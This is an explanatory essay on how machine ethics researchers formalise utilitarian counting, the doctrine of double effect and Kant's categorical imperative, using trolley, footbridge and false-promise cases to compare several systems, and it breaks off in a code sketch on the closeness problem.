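# The Doctrine of Double Effect and Kant's Categorical Imperative as Hard Cases for Machine Ethics

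## What do the three principles ask a decision-maker to check?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to enable machines to tell which of their possible actions are morally acceptable. It grew as engineers began to build self-driving cars and household robots, whose decisions can injure people without a human approving each one. Researchers usually ask only whether an action is obligatory, permissible or impermissible under a given moral principle. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, describes the aim as building artificial moral agents, programs that can reason about obligation and prohibition and guide their own actions by the result. Someone must first choose a principle and write it in a form that a machine can apply. Researchers have tried this with utilitarian counting, the doctrine of double effect and Kant's categorical imperative,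 which differ considerably in what a program must know before it can classify an action.

### The principles in plain words

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) describes utilitarianism as a duty to perform the available action that leads to the best possible situation. A decision-maker lists the options, predicts the outcome of each, adds up the good and bad in each outcome, and compares the totals. The agent's intentions and the way the result came about matter only if they change the outcome. Any option with a total below the highest is impermissible.

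The doctrine of double effect began as an answer to a question about self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. Thomas Aquinas replied, in the *Summa Theologica* article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The defender intends to stay alive and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, because the act is then out of proportion to its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits this passage with introducing the principle, and gives the modern version, in which a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good even though it would be impermissible as a means to that good. Traditional Catholic writers treat the ban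 on killing an innocent person as a means as absolute. In some secular versions, harm as a means is not always wrong but needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

The doctrine of double effect depends on what "intend" means, which Foot (1967) explained in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. People strictly intend both their ends and their means, however much they regret the means. They do not strictly intend consequences that they foresee but aim at neither as ends nor as means. Foot used Jeremy Bentham's term "oblique intention" for how people relate to these foreseen consequences, and stated the doctrine as the thesis that it is sometimes permissible to bring about obliquely what one may not intend directly.

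The doctrine permits foreseen but unintended harm only sometimes. Foot gives the example of merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous. They do not need anyone to die, unlike the unemployed gravediggers she compares them with, who pass on the same oil to create orders for graves. The merchants are still murderers, because earning a living cannot justify killing people, whether the deaths are intended or only foreseen. A decision-maker who follows the doctrine therefore has to check both the role the harm plays and whether the good is large enough to justify it. The formal versions divide these checks into five conditions, which cover the act, the agent's goals, the harm and the balance of good and bad.

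In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant looked for a command that binds every rational being, whatever that being wants. He called it the categorical imperative. Most practical advice, by contrast, binds only people who want a certain result, and anyone can escape it by giving up that aim. Kant insisted that there is only one categorical imperative, but he formulated it in several ways, and machine ethics researchers have worked mainly on two of them.

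Under the universal law test, a person should act only on a maxim that he can also will as a law for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person actually acts on, shaped by his wishes and often by his ignorance. Olson writes maxims in the form "I will do [action] for [purpose]". To run the test, the agent imagines a world in which everyone with that purpose acts in that way, as if the maxim were a law of nature. He then asks whether he can will that world without contradiction, though philosophers still disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant meant. Olson warns against a common misreading, in which the agent asks whether he would like such a world.

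Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating any person, oneself included, merely as a means, and requires always treating each person also as an end. The word "merely" matters because a passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home without wronging the driver. Kant bases the formula on the claim that things have only relative worth, as means, whereas persons exist as ends in themselves. When he discusses examples, he adds a requirement that is easier to apply, which is that the person acted on must be able to share the action's purpose.

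### The switch, the footbridge and the false promise

In Foot's original trolley case, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot compared this with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. In each case one person dies instead of five, yet most people would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled at the judge. The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation, which is that the driver foresees a death but the judge intends one. If the man on the track escaped, the driver would have no reason to kill him, whereas the judge can stop the riot only if the innocent man dies. Foot came to prefer a different explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to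 help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would be injuring one man to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged that account by changing the agent. In her version, the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, he injures nobody but fails to save five people. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns onto a side track and kills one. Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it, which is a problem for anyone who explains the difference by the stricter duty not to injure. Lindner and colleagues use this version, which is called "the switch" from here on.

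In the footbridge case, from the same article, the agent stands on a bridge above the track, next to a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. A trolley is heading for five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to shove the man into its path, which will kill him. Everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

Philosophers dispute these verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson herself argued in 2008 that the bystander should leave the switch alone, and other critics deny that double effect explains why throwing it would be permissible. A formaliser can still use the two cases without taking a side, because they have the same numbers of dead and saved and differ only in how the five are saved.

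In Kant's example of a false promise, a man in distress wants to borrow money. He knows that he will not be able to repay it, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a fixed date. His maxim is roughly: when I think I am short of money, I will borrow and promise to repay, although I know that I never will.

If everyone in such distress did the same, no lender would believe the promise, and the borrower could not get the money by making one. The maxim therefore fails the universal law test. It fails the formula of humanity more directly, because the lender thinks he is making a loan and cannot share the borrower's purpose of keeping the money.

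A utilitarian, by contrast, needs figures for the borrower's relief, the lender's loss and any damage the lie does to trust between people. One broken promise among millions of loans does little damage to that trust, so if the borrower is desperate and the lender rich, the total may well favour lying. Kant concedes that the lie might be compatible with the borrower's own future welfare, but replies that the question is whether it is right. He tests it by the consequences of everybody's lying instead of the consequences of this one lie, even though nobody expects everybody to lie.

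### The count as a planning problem

To turn stories into programs, Lindner and colleagues borrow terms from automated planning, the field that builds programs for working out sequences of actions. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, made up of facts such as "the lever points left" or "the man is alive". An *action* has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, the facts that it changes. The *goal* is the set of facts that the agent wants to hold at the end, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. A *utility function* assigns numbers to facts and actions according to how good or bad they are. An action's number, called its action label, marks the action as good, neutral or bad in itself, regardless of its consequences. The formalism also includes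 events that happen by themselves at fixed times, such as the trolley's movement.

They evaluate whole plans instead of single actions. This is essential for counting, because an action that lowers the total now may be a necessary step towards a much better ending. A program that checked each step on its own would forbid that action and miss the better ending.

In their model of the switch the lever starts on the right, the setting that sends the trolley towards the five. One action is available, pulling the lever. At the first time step the trolley rolls onto whichever track the lever selects, and at the second it hits whoever is standing there. The goal is that the five are alive. The utility function gives +5 if the five are alive and −5 if they are dead, +1 if the one man is alive and −1 if he is dead, and 0 to the positions of lever and trolley. The value of a state is the sum over the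 facts that hold in it:

- Pull the lever: 5 − 1 = 4.
- Do nothing: −5 + 1 = −4.

The footbridge model is smaller. The only action is pushing, which turns "the man is on the bridge" into "the man is dead on the track". If he is still on the bridge at the first time step, the trolley carries on and kills the five. The values are the same as before:

- Push the man: 5 − 1 = 4.
- Do nothing: −5 + 1 = −4.

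Utilitarian counting therefore makes pulling and pushing obligatory, and doing nothing impermissible in both cases. A rule that receives only these totals can't distinguish the cases, because both give 4 for acting and −4 for doing nothing.

Lindner and colleagues label the two actions differently, giving pulling 0 and pushing −1, but the labels don't affect the count because the sum includes only the facts in the final state. Adding the label to the sum would not always protect the man on the bridge, because a large enough crowd outweighs any number the programmer picks. With the current label, pushing would score 3, which is still higher than the −4 for doing nothing. The label would have to be below −8 for doing nothing to score higher. A label of −9 is enough when five people are in danger (−5 for pushing, −4 for doing nothing), but not when six are (−4 for pushing, −5 for doing nothing).

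A defender of the non-absolute version of double effect could accept a threshold of that kind. But the label applies to every push, whatever its purpose. If its value is −9, it also rules out shoving a man *off* the track to save his life, since that rescue scores 1 − 9 = −8 and leaving him to die scores −1. For double effect, the relevant difference is that on the footbridge the trolley stops because the man's body is in its way, whereas at the switch the five would survive just as well if the side track were empty. A program can detect this difference only from a description of what causes what, which the totals don't contain.

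The inputs that each principle needs look like this:

| Principle | What the program needs as input | In the three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian counting | Values of outcomes only | Five alive +5, one dead −1 |
| Doctrine of double effect | Values, action labels, the agent's goals and the causal structure | Pushing −1; the goal that the five live; what stops the trolley |
| Categorical imperative: universal law test | A maxim and a model of a world in which everyone acts on it | "I will promise falsely to get money"; how lenders behave once everyone does so |
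| Categorical imperative: formula of humanity | The agent's purpose, the persons the plan makes use of, and whether they could share the purpose | Whether the lender could agree to a loan that the borrower will never repay |

All three principles require a model of what the available actions lead to. Double effect uses the same outcome values as utilitarianism and adds further checks, so a programmer who has already built a utilitarian planner could extend it to apply double effect. The planner could not be extended in the same way to apply the universal law test, which does not use the values of outcomes and requires a prediction about a society that nobody has observed.

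### Three senses of "harder"

One principle can be harder than another to state, to supply with facts, or to compute, and a principle that does badly in one of these respects may do well in another. Counting is therefore not necessarily easier overall than the other two principles.

A principle is *harder to state* if it is difficult to write a definition that captures it. The count takes one line to define: a plan is permissible if the agent could reach no state with a higher sum than the one in which the plan ends. Double effect first requires a definition of "means", which is not trivial. Thomson considered the proposal that an agent uses one person to save five only if he could not have saved them had that person vanished just beforehand. This gives the expected answers for the switch and the footbridge, but she still found it too simple. The formula of humanity has the same problem because,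 as she also remarked, it is not obvious what it is to treat a person as a means only. For the universal law test, Olson, writing in 2026, quotes Lindner and Bentzen's 2018 assessment that its formalisation was in effect an open problem. He names only one later paper, by Singh, as an exception before he presents his own logic.

A principle is *harder to supply with facts* if, once it has been defined, the facts that the definition refers to are difficult to obtain. Trolley stories hide this difficulty because they supply all the facts. Foot pointed out that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the side track would die. Similarly, when a self-driving car might swerve onto a pavement, it is not certain whether there are pedestrians there. This uncertainty affects both the count and double effect, but the principles otherwise require different kinds of facts.

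The count needs a number for everything that matters. The person who builds the model chooses those numbers by moral judgement, since a programmer can't establish that five lives are worth exactly five times one life by measuring the trolley or the track. Double effect needs the action labels as well as the numbers. Lindner and colleagues leave the labels to the modeller and deliberately do not require them to fit the effects, because deontology (the family of theories that judge acts by their kind and not by their results) treats actions as good or bad in themselves. This is faithful to the theory, but it also means that whoever assigned −1 to "push" and 0 to "pull", when each action leaves one man dead, had already decided part of the footbridge case before the program ran.

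For Olson, the main attraction of the universal law test is that the programmer does not have to list bad acts. A machine with the rule "do not harm" will classify a surgeon's cutting into a willing patient as wrong until somebody adds an exception, and there will always be more exceptions to add. Olson's logic is supposed to work without such built-in moral judgements, provided that it has enough ordinary, non-moral background knowledge, which is a lot to require. For the false promise, Kant already supplied the knowledge that lenders lend on trust and would stop if every needy borrower lied. For a maxim that no philosopher has worked through, the programmer would be spared some moral judgements but would need to predict how people would behave if everybody adopted it.

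A principle is *harder to compute* if checking a plan against it takes much more work as the planning problem grows. The trolley cases are too small to show this, since each has only two possible endings. A modest planning problem with thirty independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. To show that a plan passes the utilitarian test, a program has to establish that no reachable state is better than the one the plan leads to, which can mean searching far beyond the plan. To check double effect, the program has to examine the plan's parts, which can also take a lot of work, but it does not have to compare the plan with every alternative. Lindner and colleagues found that the utilitarian test is harder to compute than double effect, under the assumptions that computer scientists usually make.

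## How is the doctrine of double effect turned into a procedure?

Lindner and colleagues turn the doctrine of double effect into a check on a finished plan. The program simulates the plan from the starting state to the final state and then tests five conditions. A plan is permissible if it meets all of them:

1. No action in the plan has a negative action label.
2. At least one fact in the goal has a positive value.
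3. No fact in the goal has a negative value.
4. No harmful fact in the final state is a means to a fact in the goal.
5. The values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than 0.

Conditions 2 and 3 deal with intention. A planner works towards an explicit goal, so the program can treat the facts in the goal as what the agent intends. For condition 4, the program uses a deletion test. It removes the harmful effect from the plan, runs the simulation again, and classifies the harm as a means if the goal no longer holds.

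The switch and the footbridge come out as follows:

| Condition | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Action labels | Pulling has label 0: pass | Pushing has label −1: **fail** |
| 2. Something good in the goal | "The five are alive" is worth +5: pass | The same goal: pass |
| 3. Nothing bad in the goal | The goal contains no other fact: pass | The same goal: pass |
| 4. No harm as a means | Without the one man's death, the trolley is still on the side track and the five live: pass | Without "the man is dead on the track", he is still on the bridge and the trolley kills the five: **fail** |
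| 5. Total above 0 | 5 − 1 = 4: pass | 5 − 1 = 4: pass |

Pulling is therefore permissible and pushing is not. The program can also output its two reasons for ruling out pushing, which are that the act is bad in itself and that the man's death serves as a means. Either reason is enough, so if a programmer thought the label −1 prejudged the case and changed it to 0, pushing would still fail condition 4.

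The five conditions permit pulling the lever but don't require it, whereas utilitarianism requires it because it saves more lives. The conditions don't settle whether a bystander may leave the lever alone, because a plan must by definition reach its goal, and doing nothing doesn't save the five people.

### Intentions that a program can prove

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argue that a program needs information about what an agent intends as well as what it values. They imagine two self-driving systems with the same utility function and the same available actions. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. When each system has to hit either a person or a dog, both hit the dog. Only the system without this intention complies with the doctrine. Utilities alone would not reveal the difference, because an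 agent can value something without intending it. Most people would highly value winning a million dollars, but they do not intend to win it because they know it is out of their reach.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions mostly resemble the five above. The action must not be forbidden. Its net utility must exceed some positive number, γ (gamma). The agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad ones, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. They add a condition that Lindner and colleagues do not have. If there are bad effects, the agent must prefer that the situation were different and it did not have to act. They also express this by saying that the action is unavoidable. They include this condition because people normally invoke the doctrine in situations they would prefer not to be in, and because the other conditions do not guarantee that it holds.

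Nobody in this group has yet programmed the added condition. To test it, a program would have to work out what the agent would prefer if circumstances were different, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left that for future work. Four years later, in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) restated the full list of conditions and again left this one for later.

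Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write the remaining conditions in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. Its core is the event calculus, a way of recording which facts hold at which times and which events start or end them. They add operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. Each operator takes an agent and a time, so **K**(*a*, *t*, *φ*) means "agent *a* knows at time *t* that *φ*". The statement *φ* can contain further operators, so a formula can express that one agent knows what another intends. The obligation operator also takes a situation, because simpler logics of obligation, which omit it, lead to known contradictions.

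Ordinary logic handles statements about what somebody knows, believes or intends badly because it allows two names for the same thing to be swapped. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary relation, a program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premise. The calculus blocks this substitution inside such statements.

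In this logic, each condition depends on what a program can prove from its background knowledge. An action passes the first condition if the program cannot prove that it is forbidden, so a prohibition that the programmer forgot to write down has no effect. Likewise, the agent passes the condition on intentions if the program cannot prove that it has bad ones. But an action passes the condition on harm as a means only if the program can prove that the harm does not bring about the good. Incomplete background knowledge can therefore make the check too lenient about prohibitions and intentions, and too strict about means.

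Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the system on two of the 19 trolley problems that Hauser and colleagues used in a 2007 study of human judgment. The two problems are versions of the switch and footbridge cases in which two people are in danger instead of five, and a third will die if the agent acts. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5.

The programmers supplied the agent's duty to save the two people but not its intention, which the calculus derives from the duty by a rule. If the agent knows what situation it is in, believes that in this situation it ought to keep the two alive, and does have that duty, then it intends to keep them alive. The simulations therefore never tested the intention conditions, because the agent's only duty was a good one and it had no bad intention for the program to find.

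The system permitted the switch and rejected the push. Unlike the planning model, it rejected the push only because the death was a means, since its background knowledge did not forbid pushing itself. The switch scenario took 39 formulas and the push scenario 38. Simulating events took about 0.6 seconds without the action, 1.1 seconds with the switch and 0.8 seconds with the push. The theorem prover then checked prohibition and intention for both scenarios in 0.57 seconds. Showing that the death was not a means in the switch scenario took 0.49 seconds, and rejecting the push took 0.055 seconds. These times are short, but the scenarios are tiny, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems because no procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive.

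The 2021 simulations involve guns with a built-in program that can lock them. In the first, the program proves in less than a second that it must lock an attacker's weapon. In the second, it takes three seconds to prove that it must not lock the weapon of a police officer who can save four colleagues by killing the attacker. Bringsjord and colleagues appeal to the doctrine of double effect to justify the second result. That verdict depends on the attacker's death being a side effect and not the means of stopping him, but they do not explain why it is.

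### Who decides that a killing is intentional?

Each of these systems has to determine from a description of the case whether a harm is a means. An early program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, from *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), left most of that step to the programmer. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia reproduce the code in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015). If the agent turns the trolley and somebody dies, one rule records that the men have been saved with a killing of type "niKill", for not intentional. If a human being stops the train and dies, another rule labels the killing "iKill", for intentional. The program rules out every action that involves an intentional killing, then prefers the remaining action with the best consequences.

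Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer has already supplied the answer in such a program. The statement "a human stops the train and dies" does not show that the killing is intentional, so the programmer must judge each new case and write new rules for it. The objection applies to the 2007 program, but in later work Pereira and Saptawijaya used counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened otherwise, to decide whether a harm is a means to an end.

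Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to do this work itself. They used answer set programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and a solver finds every consistent way of completing them. Their description of the world contains no moral terms. It has five people on section 4 of the main track, one on section 3 of a side track, another on a bridge, and a train that moves forward one section at a time until it hits somebody. The moral rules are in a separate layer. The only moral input about outcomes is a list of rights, such as the right to stay alive, and the program classifies any event that ends a right as undesirable.

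The program identifies the means to an end by following chains of causes. An event causes the facts it starts, and a fact causes the events that could not have happened without it. One event *prevents* a second if it removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second never happens. An action is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that causes a desirable event or prevents another undesirable one. Two matching rules cover actions that prevent something desirable.

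Pushing the man off the bridge puts him on section 2 of the main track, where the train hits him. This crash is undesirable because it kills him. It also stops the train from reaching section 4, so one undesirable event prevents another and the push is impermissible. Throwing the switch also leads to a fatal crash, on the side track, but the switch has already taken the train off the main track, so the crash prevents nothing. The solver therefore returns the switch as the only permissible choice. Here too, pushing counts as neutral in itself, because Berreby and colleagues reason that pushing somebody off a bridge is wrong but that the act of pushing, unlike lying or stealing, is not wrong in itself.

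The program does not represent intention separately. Berreby and colleagues equate intending an event with using it as a means, so one set of rules covers both conditions. This is adequate for an agent whose only goal is to rescue people, but it would miss the system that likes killing dogs, because the dog's death serves no further purpose.

Their test of proportionality compares numbers of people. An action fails if a bad event it causes involves more people than a good event it causes, or than a bad event it prevents. Killing one person to save another therefore passes, but it fails under the definition of Lindner and colleagues because the total is 1 − 1 = 0. The test compares events only in pairs. Suppose an action causes two crashes with three deaths each and prevents one crash with five. Neither crash it causes involves more people than the one it prevents, so the action passes, although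 six people die to save five.

Hybrid ethical reasoning agents, or HERA, is a software library that offers robots several moral principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, give three reasons for including several. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when the principles disagree, and designers can give different robots different moral outlooks. A prototype robot called IMMANUEL uses the library to explain its moral judgments to people. Hesitation may have a drawback, however. According to the abstract in Lindner's *Felix Lindner Publications*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video of a robot facing a moral dilemma, and those who did not know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty.

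A HERA user describes a case by listing the possible actions and consequences, their values, what the agent intends by each action, and equations for what causes what. In the trolley case, one equation has the man on the side track die if the agent throws the switch, and another has the five die if the agent does not. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* have students write such descriptions in YAML, a plain text format, and run them in a notebook. The program then works out which consequences the action caused by checking whether each would still have occurred without it.

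Lindner and colleagues tried HERA on the switch and two other cases. In one, an overloaded boat will sink with all four people on board unless the crew throws the heaviest into the sea. In the other, a care robot falsely tells an elderly man that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. Utilitarian counting permits the action in all three cases. The doctrine of double effect permits the switch but forbids the lie, because the man becomes healthy by means of his false belief, which is bad.

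HERA's version of the doctrine protects the man on the footbridge but permits throwing the heaviest person overboard, because the person on the boat will drown in any case. By HERA's definition, the throw therefore doesn't cause his death, and the program has no harm to assess. Readers may disagree about whether hastening a doomed person's death is a harm. HERA's definition of a cause implies that it isn't, and the user who typed in the equations may never notice this assumption.

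### A drone that may not sacrifice itself

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, applied the doctrine to a military case they devised. A drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

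Their version has three rules: the decision must be good or neutral in itself, no bad fact may be a means to a good one, and the bad facts must be proportionate to the good ones. They do not represent intentions, and instead assume that nobody has designed the drone with harm as a goal. They also assume that both decisions are good in themselves.

The doctrine forbids the drone to save the civilians by flying into the missile's path, because the drone's destruction counts as a bad fact and is what protects them. Bonnemains and colleagues see the problem and ask whether one should not *expect* a machine to sacrifice itself when human life is at stake. The result depends on the programmer classifying the drone's loss as bad. If it were classified as neutral, the action would pass, since the other bad facts (the launcher survives and the factory is in danger) don't protect anyone. Someone therefore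 has to decide whether the loss of a machine is the kind of harm the doctrine is about.

Whether the program approves continuing the mission depends on how it compares a set of bad facts with a set of good ones. Bonnemains and colleagues have the designer state which single bad facts are proportionate to which single good facts, rather than adding up numbers. They offer two ways to extend this to sets. In one, each *bad* fact must be proportionate to at least one good fact. They assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, so the mission passes. In the other, each *good* fact must have at least one bad fact proportionate to it. Harm to the civilians is not proportionate to keeping the drone intact, which is one of the good facts, so the mission fails.

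Both methods have odd consequences that follow from their definitions. With the method that checks each bad fact, one important good can justify any number of harms, because the program weighs each harm against it separately. Adding a minor benefit can make an acceptable plan unacceptable under the method that checks each good fact, as when the drone's survival makes the mission fail the test.

The systems divide the work between programmer and program as follows:

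| System | What the programmer supplies | What the program computes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan check with five conditions | Action labels, values, the goal, what each action does | The final state, which harms are means, the total |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Prohibitions, duties, values, γ, how the trolley moves | The course of events, the agent's intentions, which harms are means, net utility |
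| Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program | Rules that mark each killing as intentional or not | Which actions avoid intentional killing, and which of those has the better consequences |
| Berreby's answer set program | Events and what they require, rights, group sizes | Causes and preventions, which events are bad, which harms are means |
| Drone model | Whether each decision is good in itself, which facts are good or bad, what brings about what, which pairs are proportionate | Whether a decision breaks any of the three rules |
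| HERA | Causal equations, values, intentions | Which consequences the action caused, which of them are means, their total |

The systems also treat inaction differently. HERA marks the doctrine as not applicable to inaction, because refraining has no direct consequences in its models. Berreby's program has to choose between pushing and switching, so it cannot do nothing. Bonnemains and colleagues do evaluate inaction. In the footbridge case, they find pushing the man unacceptable, and they find doing nothing unacceptable too because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved, so their agent has no acceptable option.

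### Good facts that have nothing to do with the plan

In the definition by Lindner and colleagues, only condition 5 limits how much harm an agent may do as a side effect. The other conditions concern the act, the goal and the use of harm as a means. In their informal summary, the good consequences must "sufficiently outweigh" the bad ones. The formal condition requires only that the final state's total utility exceed 0, and this total includes every fact in the model, even those the plan did not affect.

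Suppose a town has 1,000 bystanders, each worth +1 while alive, whom no available action affects. A plan saves one person and kills four others as a side effect. Its only action has the label 0, its goal is that the one person lives, and none of the four deaths helps to reach that goal. The final state contains the 1,000 bystanders, the person saved and the four dead:

1,000 + 1 − 4 = 997

The total is above 0, and the plan is permissible. This example follows directly from Lindner and colleagues' definition, though they do not give it themselves. Foot's merchants, who sell poisonous cooking oil for a living, would also pass. If their income is worth +1 and four customers die, the total is again 997.

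The condition can also be too strict. If an earthquake has killed 1,000 people, each death counts as −1, and a robot can pull five survivors out of the rubble without hurting anybody, the total is 5 − 1,000 = −995, so the doctrine forbids the rescue.

Utilitarian counting does not have this problem. If the facts that no option can change have a total utility of *B*, and two options add *x* and *y*, then the count compares *B* + *x* with *B* + *y*, so *B* does not affect which is larger. Condition 5 compares *B* + *x* with 0, so the result depends on *B*, which depends on how much of the surrounding world the programmer happened to include in the model. The flaw does not show up in the trolley models because everyone in them is on one of the tracks or on the bridge.

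One repair would be to require the plan's total to be higher than the total for doing nothing. The program can simulate inaction because the planning language already includes an empty action. In the town, doing nothing leaves the 1,000 bystanders and the four alive and the one person dead, for a total of 1,000 + 4 − 1 = 1,003. The plan fails because its total is only 997. The earthquake rescue passes because without it the five would die too. The switch still passes, with a total of 4 against −4 for doing nothing.

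HERA does much the same by adding up only the consequences that the action caused. This gives 1 − 4 = −3 for the plan in the town and +5 for the rescue. But the total depends on HERA's account of causation, so it leaves out the death of the person thrown from the boat.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also leave out the uninvolved bystanders. For each moment up to a chosen time limit, they add the values of the facts that the action starts and subtract the values of those that it ends. Taken literally, this formula has the opposite fault, because saving two people by switching the trolley adds nothing to the score. Their deaths have not happened yet, so the switch does not end them. The third person's death would then make the score negative, well short of γ. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the two scenarios differ only on whether the harm is a means, so they must have counted the averted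 deaths. They ran each scenario with and without the action to calculate net utility, so they were probably already comparing the action with inaction.

Comparing an action with inaction requires defining inaction. This is easy for a bystander next to a lever, but for a car travelling at speed, "doing nothing" could mean holding the wheel still, following the lane or braking to a stop. A swerve may look better than holding the wheel still but worse than braking.

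The repair also permits harm that the agent could easily avoid. If the switch case has an empty third track, steering onto it gives 5 + 1 = 6, and steering onto the man gives 4. Both are better than the −4 for doing nothing, so the agent may kill the man even though it could save everyone. Aquinas had already ruled out more violence than the defence requires. The condition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left unprogrammed would also rule out this killing, because the empty track makes the death avoidable. To enforce that condition, the program would have to look for less harmful ways of reaching the goal, which is some of the same search through alternatives that utilitarian counting requires.

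Even a plan with no better alternative may do too much harm for too little gain. Killing 1,000 people as a side effect of saving 1,001 is better than inaction, but most defenders of the doctrine would not call it proportionate. A programmer could require a minimum ratio, such as two people saved for each one killed. The switch case would pass, since it saves five people and kills one. But the doctrine does not specify a ratio, so the programmer would have to choose one, just as the utilitarian's programmer has to choose the values.

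## How can a machine tell an intended means from a foreseen side effect?

A program with a good measure of proportionality still has to decide whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Lindner and colleagues use the deletion test for this. A fact *m* is a means to a goal fact *g* if *g* is true in the final state and the plan contains some set of actions such that *g* would be false in the final state if those actions did not have the effect *m*.

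The program keeps the other effects of the chosen actions. Without *m*, a later action may lack its preconditions. The program skips such an action and carries on with the rest, because if it stopped there, it could not check whether the goal still holds.

### Why one deletion is not enough

Lindner and colleagues use two household examples to explain why the definition refers to a set of actions. In the first, the plan is to switch on a lamp and light a candle so that somebody can see an object in a dark room. Light is plainly a means to seeing the object. But if the program deletes the effect "the room is lit" from only one of these actions, the other still lights the room. The object becomes invisible only when the program deletes the effect from both actions.

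Deleting every occurrence at once doesn't always work either. Suppose a plan presses a light's toggle switch twice. The light ends up as it began, and it still does if the program deletes both presses, so pressing seems to make no difference. Deleting only one press leaves the light in the opposite state. The program therefore has to try deleting each press alone and both together. With *n* actions that produce the effect, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 3 for two actions and 1,023 for ten.

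The same applies to harms. Suppose a plan involves poisoning a village well twice to drive the villagers out, when one dose would be enough. A program that deleted one dose at a time would fail to identify the poison as a means.

Lindner and colleagues also give an abstract example of a harm that is a means even though it would have happened anyway. In a concrete version, an automatic system checks a pump and a cellar at noon. It opens a door and frees a trapped man if the pump is running and the cellar is flooded, or if the pump is off and the cellar is dry. It also floods the cellar, whatever it finds. The agent plans a single action that starts the pump and floods the cellar before noon. If the program deletes the flood from this action, the pump is running and the cellar is dry at noon, so the door stays shut. The flood is therefore a means to freeing the man, and the doctrine forbids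 the plan. Yet if the agent had done nothing, the door would have opened and the cellar would have flooded anyway.

This verdict is defensible, because the agent's plan relies on the flood. But HERA does not count unavoidable harms, such as the death of the man thrown from the overloaded boat. A planning model that represents his being overboard and his death as a single fact, "the man has drowned overboard", would classify his death as a means, because deleting that fact puts him back on board and the boat sinks.

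### The closeness problem

In her 1967 article, Foot imagined a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave, with a party of explorers trapped behind him and flood water rising. The explorers have dynamite and might argue that they intend only to blast him out of the opening and merely foresee his death. Foot thought that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain where to draw the line. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces the closeness problem to this article. The problem is that an agent can describe its intention so narrowly that almost any harm it uses counts as a side effect.

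Jonathan Bennett later gave the objection its best-known form. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. Strictly, he needs them only to *seem* dead until the war is over. If they came back to life the day after it ended, his plan would still have worked, so he could claim that he intended the appearance of death and merely foresaw the real deaths. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the general pattern, in which an apparently intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

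Logics of intention add to the difficulty because there is good reason for them to make fine distinctions. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and knows that it will hurt, does not intend the pain, so a logic in which people intend everything that follows from what they intend would be wrong. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) goes further and presents a logic in which an agent can intend one statement without intending another that is logically equivalent to it. Such a logic can give the right answer about the patient, but similarly fine distinctions help the bomber deny intending the deaths.

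A program can run into the closeness problem without any dishonest agent, simply because the programmer described the scene in more detail. Here are two models of the footbridge:

```
Version 1: one fact about the man
  push:     man := dead on the track
  trolley:  if man = on the bridge, then five := dead

Version 2: two facts about the man
  push:     body := blocks the track;  man := dead
  trolley:  if body = on the bridge, then five := dead
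```

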